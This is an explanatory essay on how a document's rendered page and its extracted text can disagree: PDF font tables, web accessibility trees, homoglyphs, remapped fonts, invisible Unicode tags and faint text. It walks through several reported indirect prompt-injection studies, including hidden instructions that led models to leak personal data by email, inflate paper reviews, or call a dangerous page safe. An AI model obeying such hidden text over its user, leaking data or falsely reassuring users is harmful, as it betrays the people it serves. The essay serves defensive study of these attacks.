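# When rendered content and machine-readable text disagree: which one should an agent trust?

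## How one document comes to have two texts

A digital document usually exists in at least two forms. Its rendered content is what appears on the screen or printed page after software applies fonts, colours and layout. Its machine-readable text is the string of characters that a program extracts from the file without using its appearance. People read the rendered content, while search engines, screen readers and many AI systems read the text. The two normally match, and most software relies on this, but the common file formats do not enforce it.

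Suppose a company receives an invoice as a PDF and leaves the payment to an AI agent, a system that can take actions for its user. The page shows a total of $1,250, but the file's text layer, the machine-readable text used for searching, copying and reading aloud, gives the total as $7,250. A bookkeeper who opened the file would see only the first figure, and an agent working from the extracted text would receive only the second, so neither would have reason to suspect a mismatch. The mismatch could be fraud, but it could also occur because a scanner misread a worn 1 as a 7.

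### From code point to glyph and back

Computers store letters as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, assigns each character a number called its code point, which is 72 for the capital H. A font supplies the character's shape, called a glyph. This separation is deliberate. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, Unicode covers only characters, font makers are responsible for glyphs, and a font amounts to "an arbitrary mapping from Unicode characters to glyphs". Writing systems need this freedom. An Arabic letter changes form with its place in the word, one Cyrillic letter has different customary italics in Russia and Serbia, and many fonts draw "f" and "i" as a single joined glyph, called a ligature.

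*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), a study of how search engines handle odd encodings, describes how a program displays an H. The program reads the stored bytes as code points and looks up the character for each. It then applies any control characters, such as those that change the direction of the text, and draws the remaining characters with the glyphs of the chosen font. This process loses information because many different strings of code points produce the same picture. For example, the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н have separate code points, but a reader cannot tell them apart on the screen.

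Optical character recognition (OCR) reverses this process by working out which characters an image shows. It has only the image, so it can't tell whether a lone H-shaped mark is the Latin letter or the Cyrillic one. OCRmyPDF's *Introduction*, part of the manual for a program that adds text to scanned PDFs, uses the word "guess" for what OCR does. The program's OCR engine sometimes reports gibberish as text, may join lines across two columns, and does worse on poorer scans. An H stored as code point 72 will usually still be 72 after rendering and OCR, but this isn't guaranteed.

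### Why a PDF keeps drawing and text apart

Adobe developed the PDF format in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on every machine. To do that, a file has to specify which shapes to paint and where, but not which letters they represent. *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022), an article from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traces the H of "Hello World!" through a PDF made with Microsoft Word. The drawing instructions represent the H with the code 33, which in ordinary text would be an exclamation mark, and the font inside the file draws an H for that code. A separate table, ToUnicode, maps 33 to 72, the Unicode value for H, so a person who copies the word gets "Hello".

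The viewer never uses this table when it draws the page. The PDF Association, an industry body for the format, describes two lookups for every piece of text, one to find the outline to display and one to find the meaning for search or copying. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, stress that this independence is not a defect. The format's designers added the table so that search and accessibility would work with unusual fonts, long before anyone gave PDFs to language models, and the PDF standard does not require the displayed page and the extracted text to match.

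Where the table is missing, extraction software has to guess. It may infer the letter from the font's name for the glyph or, failing that, treat the raw code as a code point, which in Allison's file would turn the H into "!". Different programs guess differently, so one file can yield several texts. Allison shows a 2002 conference paper that people can read on screen but whose extracted text is useless, while OCR on the page images gives slightly noisy but serviceable text. Useless text at least gets noticed. Hendall (2026), in *Why PDF/A’s conformance level “b” fails machine reading*, considers plausible wrong text more dangerous, because the software raises no error and later steps accept the result. Level "b" of PDF/A, a version of the format for long-term archives, guarantees that a document will look the same decades from now but does not require the table, so an archive can fully meet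 the standard and still be unreadable to a machine. A stricter level, "u", adds the requirement.

Extracted text can also come out in the wrong order. A PDF stores text as short runs, each with coordinates on the page. The runs can be stored in any order, and the PDF Association notes that this order commonly differs from reading order. Some programs that write PDFs also leave out the spaces between words. Extraction software typically sorts the runs by position and infers the spaces from the widths of the letters. On an invoice with descriptions in one column and amounts in another, a sorting error can attach the total to the wrong description even when every digit is correct.

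### One web page, several inputs

A browser also builds several representations of a page. It converts the page's markup into the Document Object Model, or DOM, an internal tree of all the elements, their attributes and their text. It combines the DOM with the style rules to work out a layout, then paints the page that a screenshot captures. It also uses the DOM and the layout to derive an accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. An entry in this tree has a name, a role such as button or link, a state such as checked or collapsed, and sometimes a longer description, according to *Accessibility tree*, MDN's reference page for web developers.

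Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works* lists ways in which the DOM, the accessibility tree and the rendered page can differ. Style rules can generate text that is not in the DOM, such as the numbers in a list. The DOM can hold elements that the browser never displays. A page's author can also remove a sidebar from the accessibility tree while leaving it visible on the page. So none of the three contains everything in the other two. *TimeWarp* (2026), an evaluation of web agents, prints one Wikipedia home page in all three forms. The markup surrounds a few words with tags and attributes, the tree reduces each link to a line giving its role, its name and whether a user can click it, and the screenshot shows the page as a visitor would see it.

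A channel is a route by which an agent observes a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by their main channel. OpenAI's Operator, the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google, and Skyvern work primarily from screenshots. The open-source framework Browser Use parses the page's underlying markup, and WebSurfer, part of the AutoGen framework, relies on the accessibility tree. An agent that reads screenshots may have to scroll to find a button far down the page, while one that reads the DOM may have the button from the start. Kang and colleagues point out that such an agent may also have material that a person looking at the page would not see.

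Designers give agents different inputs for practical reasons. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the raw DOM is too unwieldy for realistic sites and the accessibility tree is far more compact, but many sites label their elements badly, so designers add screenshots to fill the gaps. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web software, uses screenshots alone for its main results because every application has a screen but not all expose clean structured data. It also supports using the accessibility tree alone or both together. Readers can't always infer an agent's inputs from its name. Browser Use counts as a DOM reader in Kang and colleagues' scheme, but in *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, agents running on Browser Use received a screenshot with marks on it as well as text from the DOM.

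When a user uploads a document, the ingestion pipeline, the software that turns the file into model input, determines which channel the model receives. Many pipelines extract the text and pass it on, and the user usually never sees it. Others render each page as an image and pass it to OCR or to a model that can read images. For the invoice, a text-extracting pipeline delivers $7,250 and a rendering pipeline delivers $1,250. A combined pipeline delivers both figures and leaves the model to deal with the conflict. All seven commercial services that Liu and Ming tested let through at least one kind of mismatch.

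### Instructions and false facts

Much of the research on hostile documents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an AI system will read, to make the system follow them instead of its user. A language model receives the user's request and the document as text in the same input, and it can mistake a sentence in the document for part of the request. On the invoice, the attack might be an instruction in the text layer to send the money to a different account.

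The invoice as described contains no planted command, only a wrong total of "$7,250". An agent that pays it has settled the bill as its user asked but has one fact wrong. Liu and Ming planted only harmless claims and short answers in their experiments, asked models only to summarise the document or answer from it, and left the question of whether a model would obey a planted command to other work. The same mismatch between page and text can carry either a command or a false fact, but a defence against commands may not stop false facts. A wrong total is not an instruction, so it will pass a filter that looks for imperative sentences, and a model that has learned to ignore orders inside documents has no reason to ignore it.

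### Honest disagreement

Page and text also disagree for good reasons, sometimes to help people. A photograph contains no text, so a careful author attaches a written description, which a screen reader reads aloud but the screen does not show. PDF has a similar feature, ActualText, which lets an author supply replacement text for part of the page. Kirkpatrick (2016), writing from Adobe after consulting colleagues who work on PDF and fonts, called it the proper mechanism wherever the text's appearance does not match its meaning, and said that software that ignores it violates the standard.

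Web pages have screen-reader labels that serve a similar purpose. Such a label overrides every other source for an element's name, as the New Zealand Government's *Accessible names* explains, so an outdated label still takes precedence over the visible text. *The visible label must be included in the accessible name*, guidance from Britain's NHS, advises against redundant labels because editors later change the visible words without updating the label. A button could then read "Pay now" on the screen but still be "Continue" in the accessibility tree, without anyone intending to deceive.

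Scans are a different case. When an office scans a paper invoice, the scanner's software may run OCR and lay the resulting characters invisibly over the image so that users can select and search the text. Any recognition errors carry over into this invisible text. Allison names old scanners, poor images and weak OCR engines as sources of error, and any of them would be an innocent explanation for the $7,250.

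Collapsed panels are even more ordinary. A supplier's payment page may keep its terms in a panel that opens when clicked. Before it is opened, the terms can be in the DOM while the screen shows only the panel's heading, and the accessibility tree marks the panel as collapsed.

Other cases come from software bugs. *Incorrect ToUnicode table mapping for ligatures in PDF* (awkawk, 2009) reported that a word processor exported "description" as "descripton". The font drew "t" and "i" as one ligature, and the exported file mapped that ligature to "t" alone. The word looked correct on the page, but anyone who copied it or heard it through a screen reader got the misspelling.

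Even the people who build PDF viewers find it hard to tell honest replacement text from deceptive replacement text. *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*, a developers' note on PDFium, the PDF engine in Chrome, discusses an old check that made the engine ignore replacement text in some circumstances. The developers were not sure why the check existed, but thought it may have been meant to reduce phishing in which the copied text deliberately differs from the drawn text. They objected that an attacker could easily get around the check, while legitimate documents suffered. Flagging every irregularity would also affect legitimate documents, since even ordinary academic papers set off the scanner that Liu and Ming built.

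### Soundness and completeness

A useful definition of disagreement has to ignore the misspelled "descripton" but catch the $7,250. Liu and Ming's definition does this by comparing claims instead of characters. For a document D, V(D) is the set of claims a person can see on the page, and Xₑ(D) is the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces. The extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if Xₑ(D) omits nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task. Whether a claim is material also depends on the task. In their tests, a claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction would change the facts of the expected summary or the answer to the question. They apply the same two conditions to the model's final output, which lets them check the extracted text and the answer separately.

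The invoice's extraction is unsound because the text layer contradicts the visible total, and incomplete because it omits the $1,250 that the agent needs to pay correctly. An extraction can also fail only one of these conditions. If the text layer had contained both totals, the extraction would have been complete but unsound. Now suppose the page shows charges of $7,250, a deposit of $6,000 already paid and a balance of $1,250, and the extractor drops the last two lines. Every claim in the text is visible on the page, so the extraction is sound but incomplete, and an agent relying on it will probably overpay by $6,000. A search for added text would not detect this error. A description of the supplier's logo would add a claim that the page does not spell out, but it would break neither condition because it has no bearing on the payment.

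Liu and Ming wrote these definitions for PDFs, and applying them to other formats takes some care. A printed page shows everything at once, but on a web page V(D) depends on what the reader has opened. Whether payment terms inside a collapsed panel are visible or absent claims depends on whether V(D) includes content that takes a click to reveal.

The definitions also take the visible page as the reference, which is reasonable when the worry is that a model will act on something its user never saw, but the visible page can be wrong. If the supplier is owed $7,250 and someone has altered only the visible total, the text layer is still unsound by this definition, even though an agent that follows it pays the right amount.

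## Look-alike characters and remapped fonts

The link between a character and its shape can fail in two ways. Homoglyphs are different characters that look the same in an ordinary font, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н. In a remapped font, someone has altered the font itself, or the table that turns a file's codes back into text, so that the letters on the page differ from the letters software reads.

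Replacing letters with homoglyphs leaves a word looking almost unchanged, but the resulting string usually doesn't match any word the software can recognize. With a remapped font, the page can show one readable sentence while the machine-readable text contains a different readable sentence. Both sentences can consist entirely of ordinary letters, so a search for unusual characters will find nothing.

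### One Cyrillic letter in a domain name

If the last "a" of "wikipedia" in the domain name wikipedia.org is replaced with the Cyrillic а, the name looks the same in most fonts, but the Latin letter has code point 97 and the Cyrillic letter has code point 1072. The domain name system, the directory that browsers use to find a website's server, traditionally handles only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so a browser first converts any other name into those characters using a standard called Punycode. The altered name becomes xn--wikipedi-86g.org, which a different person can register and point at a different server.

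In December 2001, *The Homograph Attack*, by Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher of the Technion in Israel, described deception with look-alike characters. To show it was feasible, they registered a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. In early 2005, a demonstration at the hacker conference ShmooCon used a Cyrillic "a" in PayPal's name, and browsers that supported international names took visitors to a spoofed site. Popular browsers still had trouble displaying such names properly in April 2017. The deception also works within the Latin alphabet. One phishing scam used "PayPaI", with a capital I in place of the final l, and "rn" can pass for "m" in many fonts. But international domain names gave fraudsters far more look-alikes, including eleven lower-case Cyrillic letters that are identical or nearly identical to Latin ones.

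The Unicode Consortium's standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* includes a table of confusable characters. The table assigns each one a prototype, the character or short string it resembles. To compare two names, software replaces every character with its prototype and checks whether the results, called skeletons, are the same. The Cyrillic "а" has the Latin "a" as its prototype, so the two versions of wikipedia.org have the same skeleton. The prototype of "m" is "rn", so "rnicrosoft" and "microsoft" also have the same skeleton. A skeleton is useful only for comparison, and the standard warns against displaying or storing it as if it were the original text.

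A match in this table shows that two strings look alike, but not that anyone meant to deceive. The Russian word сор, meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English word "cop". Software can narrow the search by looking for names that mix alphabets, since a single Cyrillic letter inside an English word is rarely an accident. This rule misses names written entirely in Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. The table also can't cover every font, and two characters that are distinct in one may be indistinguishable in another.

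A link's code points determine where it leads, because the browser sends its request based on the stored characters, not the shapes on the screen. An agent working from a screenshot could therefore reach two different sites from the same image. Clicking the altered link would take it to the impostor's server, but if it read the name from the image and typed it into the address bar, it would probably type the Latin letter and reach the real Wikipedia.

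Code points are much weaker evidence of what a reader understood. Suppose a customer sees a familiar supplier's name in a payment link and tells an agent to go ahead. The code points can show that the link leads to a stranger, but the customer still agreed to pay the supplier. An agent that reported only "the user approved this address" would misstate the customer's decision, even with the characters right. The agent needs the stored characters to identify the destination and the visible name to understand what the customer approved.

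### Searching for a name that looks right

Search engines also match stored characters, so homoglyphs can be used to control what people find. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a blog post by the researchers behind the search-engine study described earlier, describes a hypothetical seller promoting a bogus drug on social media. The seller replaces one character of the drug's name with a rare look-alike and uses the same spelling on several fake websites. A buyer who copies the name from the post into a search engine gets the seller's pages instead of the genuine medical sources that would normally dominate the results, while a regulator who types the name by hand is very unlikely to see those pages.

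Boucher and colleagues tested this with a copy of Simple English Wikipedia. For Google and Bing, they published 100 articles in eight versions each, including an unaltered one and one that replaced every character with a randomly chosen homoglyph. They counted an altered page as hidden if an ordinary search for its title failed to return it among the top results, and as surfaced if a search containing the same alteration did return it. Homoglyphs hid all the altered pages that Google had indexed and about 98% of those on Bing. Surfacing worked well on Google but less reliably on Bing, where altered searches found their pages less often than ordinary searches found unaltered pages. On Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, they indexed the whole encyclopaedia of 224,219 articles, and hiding worked about 99% of the time.

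Replacing every letter is a much larger change than putting one Cyrillic letter into a drug's name, and readers might notice some of the substitutes. In another experiment, closer to the drug example, the researchers altered between one and nine characters in each of 100 ordinary questions and searched the open web. The more characters they altered, the more the results differed from the normal ones. With nine homoglyphs, their measure of mismatch rose by 77% on Google and 88% on Bing. A single change had less effect, possibly because its random position often left the important words intact. A seller could avoid this by choosing which word to alter.

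The search engines' chatbots were no better protected. Boucher and colleagues gave article titles to Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard, and compared the web sources each cited for normal and altered titles. Homoglyphs raised the mismatch by 93% on Bing's chatbot and by 100% on Bard. Both products date from 2023, and later models may recognise such spellings more easily. But a model that recognises the word can still get bad sources if it passes the altered string to a search engine that doesn't.

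Homoglyphs also disrupt models that only process text. *Bad Characters*, a 2022 paper by three of the same researchers, had shown this, and the search study extended the work to summarising software. The disruption probably occurs because a model's vocabulary contains few or no words spelled with the substitute characters, so the model receives a normal-looking sentence as a series of nearly meaningless units. In tests on 500 altered news articles, three summarisers produced summaries that had little in common with their usual ones. The plagiarism checker in Grammarly, a writing assistant, failed to recognise any of 50 well-known quotations after the researchers altered them.

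The researchers propose either warning users about suspicious characters or replacing them with common ones before searching. OCR would have much the same effect as replacement, since it would read a picture of the drug's name as ordinary Latin letters. Replacement or OCR would help a search engine find genuine medical sources. But applying either to a link before checking its destination would be a mistake, because it would erase the one character that distinguishes the impostor's address from the real one.

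### Fonts as a substitution cipher

Replacing unusual characters does not help against a remapped font, because the text may contain none. The file stores one set of letters and the font draws another, so software that extracts the text without consulting the font recovers only the stored letters. As section one described, a PDF uses separate lookups for drawing and for extraction, and altering either one is enough to make the displayed and extracted text disagree.

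Researchers were studying this problem well before people gave documents to chatbots. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) examined three kinds of service that extracted text from PDFs and ignored the fonts. According to the abstract, these services avoided OCR because of the computation it requires.

One target was the software that conferences use to assign papers to reviewers. It compares the frequent, distinctive words in a submission with those in each reviewer's own publications. An author could steer a paper towards a friendly reviewer by changing the words that software extracts from it without changing how it looks. Markwood and colleagues demonstrated this on their own reproduction of the system used by INFOCOM, a networking conference, using 114 committee members, 2,094 of their publications and 100 test papers. They also altered ten published papers so that the plagiarism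 checker Turnitin would report only a small, natural-looking overlap with existing work. No overlap at all would have looked suspicious, because even unrelated papers share common phrases.

For the third test, they submitted five well-known papers whose visible text didn't match the extracted text to search engines. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed the masked content, although Yahoo! at first treated it as spam. Google indexed the papers but later removed them, so in 2017 it evidently had some way to handle the problem that its competitors lacked.

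Markwood and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which software could draw each character that a document uses from each embedded font and check whether it looks as it should. This involves only 100 to 2,000 characters, while running OCR on the whole document may involve 50,000 to 75,000. Their checker needed a list of acceptable homoglyphs, because OCR can mistake a letter such as the Icelandic þ for "p", which would make an unaltered font appear to have the wrong shape.

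### Harmless on the page, an instruction in the text

Language models gave the old mismatch a new use because they may follow instructions in text that a search engine would only index. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, which shares an author with *PDF Mirage*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed instructions in web pages and PDFs and used altered fonts to display them as harmless text. A model that receives the extracted text gets a plain instruction, so the font doesn't affect whether it obeys, but a person could read the page carefully and still have no warning. The study's success rates are therefore best read as rates of indirect prompt injection when a person checking the page would miss the instructions.

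The first experiment measured how often a model passed the hidden content on to its user. The hidden instructions were either to insert a corporate slogan or to push an answer towards a political perspective. In PDFs, the slogan instructions succeeded in 70% of trials and the political ones in about 63%. In web pages, the figures were about 47% and 20%. The researchers suggest that a web page's complicated markup interfered with the instructions, while a PDF's simpler structure preserved them. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause.

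Xiong and colleagues also compared six models: Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, at about 77% for slogans and 80% for political content, while the older Claude models had rates of about 50% and 39%. They concluded that greater language ability might make models easier to manipulate. Comparing one company's newer model with another's older ones only weakly supports that conclusion, since the companies also train their models differently.

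The second experiment tested whether a hidden instruction could make a model leak personal information. The researchers connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gmail through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. The user had already authorised the model to send email and had mentioned some personal information in the conversation. A document then carried a hidden instruction to email that information to the attacker. Each condition had 60 trials, all with invented data.

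When the instruction asked openly, the model sent names in 50% of trials, ages in 67%, phone numbers in 43% and locations in 30%, but never Social Security or credit card numbers. If the user had earlier asked it to send a legitimate email, the rates for the less sensitive information rose to between 63% and 97%. Instructions that disguised their purpose were more effective, and the model then sent Social Security numbers in 20% of trials and credit card numbers in 30%. So its refusals depended partly on recognising what it was being asked to reveal, which a change of wording could prevent.

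The paper's regression supports only part of this account. Each step up in the sensitivity of the data clearly reduced the odds of a leak, by roughly three-quarters. The effects of an earlier email and of disguised wording were not statistically significant, even though the paper describes the wording as decisive. The success rates show that such leaks were possible with this model, but they are a less reliable guide to how much each circumstance contributed.

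A year later, three of the same researchers helped to lead a larger study of models that review scientific papers, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). ICML, a large machine-learning conference, allowed some use of language models in reviewing in 2026, and another, ICLR, had by then classified hidden instructions to such models as research misconduct. The team collected 898 papers from three past conferences and had 12 models review each one twice. For the second review, they added a single instruction to the paper, telling the model to write only a favourable review. An altered font made the instruction look like ordinary text on the page, such as a copyright notice.

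The study counted how many papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 received 8 or more once the instruction was present. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share was between about 63% and 71% at every conference. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it was 67% overall but ranged from 26% to 94% across conferences. For GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, it was under 2%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was also resistant, with at most 8% at any conference.

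This result counts against the earlier suggestion that more capable models are easier to manipulate. The newer OpenAI models were far more resistant than the older ones, while the three Gemini models hardly differed despite spanning nearly a year of releases. Resistance seems to depend on what a developer does about the problem, not just on how new the model is. GPT-5.4 still raised its score for about 10% of the papers. Some of that may be ordinary variation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can occur with commercial services even at their most predictable setting.

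The scores also don't capture all the effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely promoted a paper, but its review of the altered copy contained fewer negative points in about 39% of cases. The study tested no defences and used only one short, explicit instruction, so the low rates for some models don't show how they would handle a subtler request. The 2025 and 2026 studies also disagree on whether hidden instructions work better near the start or the end of a document, and on whether repeating them helps. In either case, a filter that inspects only the first page would be a poor safeguard.

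### Dangerous on the page, harmless in the text

Dangerous content can also be visible to the person but unintelligible to the model. LayerX, which sells browser security products, published a demonstration in March 2026 based on tests from December 2025. A visitor to its page saw instructions for finding a hidden extra in a video game. Following them would have given an outsider control of the visitor's computer. Software that read the page's underlying text found harmless fan fiction about the game, which was hidden from the visitor, and apparent gibberish, which the font displayed as the instructions.

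LayerX asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All of them missed the danger, even when the questions were designed to help them notice, and in many cases they encouraged the user to follow the page's instructions. The extraction was incomplete, as defined in section one, because it lacked the claims that mattered most to the user's question. A defence against prompt injection would not have helped, since the text contained no instruction aimed at the model.

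The company's announcement says that the technique can compromise every AI system on the market, which goes well beyond its evidence. The company tested assistants that fetched a page's HTML without fully rendering it. An agent that used a screenshot would have received the dangerous message, although it might still have misjudged it. The results also apply only to the products as they were in December 2025. Within those limits, the failure of all 11 assistants shows how common it was to judge a page's safety without fully rendering it.

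LayerX reported the problem to seven companies in December 2025 and published their responses:

| Company | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16 December | Accepted the report the next day, asked for the full 90 days before publication and fixed the problem |
| Google | 16 December | Accepted the report the next day as high priority, then closed it on 27 January 2026 because the scenario relied too heavily on social engineering |
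| Anthropic | 16 December | Closed it the same day, since its programme excludes social engineering and problems with the content of responses |
| OpenAI | 16 December | Closed it the next day for lack of sufficient impact, and called such issues out of scope |
| xAI | 16 December | Closed it the next day, since its programme excludes problems with models |
| Perplexity | 14 December | Closed it on 17 December as a known limitation of language models and not a security flaw |
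| Dia | 14 December | Closed it on 16 December, since its programme covers prompt injection only if it automatically leaks sensitive data or takes unauthorised actions |

The companies that declined had a reasonable point, because their programmes pay for flaws that let an attacker break into a system or take data, and here nothing happened until a person chose to run a command. Perplexity compared this to following bad advice from any website, but that comparison leaves out the assistant, which falsely reassured a user who doubted the advice and asked for a second opinion. LayerX suggests that an assistant that can't render a page or inspect its fonts should avoid calling the page safe. This would take little effort, and it would have prevented the worst answers even if the assistant couldn't detect altered fonts.

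*Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026), an article by the security company Malwarebytes, advises people to copy the exact command they plan to run and give that to the assistant, instead of asking about the page. On LayerX's page, this would have exposed the trick because copying takes the stored characters. The assistant would not have recognised the command, but the user would have pasted gibberish that looked nothing like the message on the screen. The command was dangerous only to someone who typed it by hand. For the bogus drug, copying leads the buyer to the fake websites, and typing is the safe choice. Whether it is safer to copy or retype text therefore depends on the kind of mismatch.

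### Different facts in each version

A remapped font can also give the model a false fact, even when the document contains no command for it to follow and the page shows nothing dangerous. Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026), a post by a maker of legal software, describes a contract that appears to be governed by Maryland law but whose underlying text says Delaware. Every AI platform tested reported Delaware when given the contract as a Word file, and most did when given a PDF. A lawyer relying on the answer could prepare for a dispute under the wrong state's law. Tritium notes that the same substitution could change a price, as on the invoice in section one.

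Tritium sells software in this market and presents a demonstration without success rates, but its comparison with two other contracts is still informative. In one, the whole text was readable on the page but gibberish to software. The leading models with access to tools detected the problem, rendered the document as an image and recovered the words with OCR. Some free services invented the contents, and one named Google as a party to the agreement. In the other contract, the only text that software couldn't read was a term extending the confidentiality obligations to successors. Some of the cheaper platforms gave wrong answers about that term when they received the Word file.

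Even the best models in Tritium's test, which had worked out how to read the fully scrambled contract, accepted "Delaware". Tritium's team suspects that agents skip the extra work of rendering and OCR when the extracted text already looks usable. That fits the results and suggests that agents fail because they don't look at the rendered page when they should, not because they can't read it. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) likewise found that systems based on OCR withstood altered fonts in PDFs, while most that extracted the text did not.

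## Text that people cannot see

Unlike a remapped font, which shows the reader the wrong words, invisible text leaves no odd character or strange word on the page to prompt a second look. "Invisible" here means that a person viewing the page in an ordinary program cannot see the text. A blind user's screen reader may still read it aloud, and a text extractor may copy it into a model's input. How the author hid the text determines whether a model that works from screenshots receives it.

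### Invisible to whom?

Undrawn text is in the file but is not legible on the rendered page. Its author may have matched its colour to the background, made it too small to read, placed it outside the visible area or stored it in a part of the file that browsers never display. Much undrawn text has a legitimate purpose, such as the OCR text behind a scanned invoice or the text that web designers place off the screen for screen readers to announce.

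Some Unicode characters are invisible in most programs. They can appear in the middle of an ordinary sentence and need no special styling to hide them, so someone who copies the sentence into another program may copy them too.

Faint text appears on the page in a colour so close to the background's that people overlook it. The letters remain in the image as small differences between pixels, which software can detect even when people can't.

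| Kind | Person looking at the page | Software reading the text | Model reading a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undrawn text | Sees nothing | Often receives it | Receives nothing legible |
| Shapeless characters | Sees nothing in most programs | Receives them unless an earlier step removes them | Receives nothing |
| Faint text | Usually misses it | Receives it if the page stores it as text, but not if it is part of a picture | May read it |

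### Characters with no shape

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post from October 2024, links to a file that seems to contain only a pair of square brackets. A script that lists the file's characters shows twelve more between the brackets, spelling "Language Log". These are tags, a set of invisible characters that duplicates the letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard. Unicode's designers meant tags to mark which language a text was in. That use has largely died out, but a few emoji still contain tags. The flag of Wales, for example, is a plain flag followed by tags that spell a code for the country.

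Each tag corresponds to a keyboard character, so a model can learn to read a row of them as words. The post quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who suggests that models' training data included tags. Rehberger wrote this in January 2024, days after Riley Goodside showed that invisible instructions in pasted text could make ChatGPT generate an image.

Several readers who opened the file saw a row of accented letters and symbols instead of empty brackets, because their software used the wrong character encoding. Mark Liberman, replying to them, thought it would be safer if programs always displayed tags as gibberish. The code-hosting site GitHub (2025) later took the milder step of showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. It advises people to open such a file in an editor that reveals the hidden characters and check that they are necessary.

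Invisible characters can also hide a visible word from software. Microsoft (2026) built a search for tag characters in email to find hidden instructions to AI systems. The first version kept flagging harmless messages that contained flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. After the company excluded those, the search turned up a huge phishing campaign that offered business loans. The senders had put a single tag character inside words such as "funding". Recipients still saw "funding", but a filter looking for that exact string would not find it. None of the messages Microsoft sampled contained instructions to an AI.

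The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February and dropped sharply after 15 May. The trick seems to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's own filter, which flagged over 99% of the messages through checks that did not depend on detecting the tags, such as the sender's reputation. The filter can also render a message as an image and run OCR on it, which recovers the whole word because the tag is invisible in the image.

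### Faint text in a screenshot

Reading a page as an image does not protect an agent from hidden text that is in the image itself. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, 21 October 2025), published by the rival browser maker Brave, describes a page with an image containing instructions in faint lettering on a coloured background. A user who took a screenshot would be unlikely to notice them. The assistant read them, treated them as commands and used the browser's tools to carry them out.

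Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet recovered the words through OCR, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. They showed that the attack was possible in that version of Comet but did not measure how often it succeeded.

Even one success shows that rendering a document does not guarantee that a model receives only what its user saw. The user and the assistant had the same image, and the browser's text did not have to differ from what the browser displayed. Comparing the rendered page with the screenshot would show no difference. But what a person sees in an image depends on contrast, screen quality and where they look, while a model receives a numerical value for every pixel. In the terms of section one, the faint instruction is part of the rendered content but not of V(D), the claims that a person can see on the page.

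Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and gave notice the next day that it would publish. Its timeline lists no reply or fix. The same post describes a different weakness in Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but could follow visible ones. When a user asked Fellou to visit a page, it sent the page's text to its model, where that text could override the user's request. Removing all invisible text would not have fixed this. Chaikin and Sahib attribute both failures to the browsers not keeping the user's words separate from the website's.

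### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers, using white or microscopic text. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial faults to list as weaknesses.

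Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites, but treats 18 as a minimum. An author could hide an instruction in the copy sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The search would also have missed any instruction in unfamiliar wording. The idea was not new. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called it an obvious extension of hidden text in job applicants' résumés, and *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that people on social media had already discussed using it on reviewers.

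Whether such an instruction works depends on both the model and what the reviewer asks for. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which hidden instructions raised AI reviewers' scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own trial they made no difference when the user asked for critical comments. Authors can also influence AI reviewers without invisible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes research in which rewording papers, without changing their science, raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average.

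Some authors admitted the practice was inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because every instruction in the sample favoured the author, whereas a trap needs only to expose the reviewer, for example with an instruction to review a completely different paper. This is a good argument about the wording, but it doesn't establish what each author intended. Lin notes that many instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

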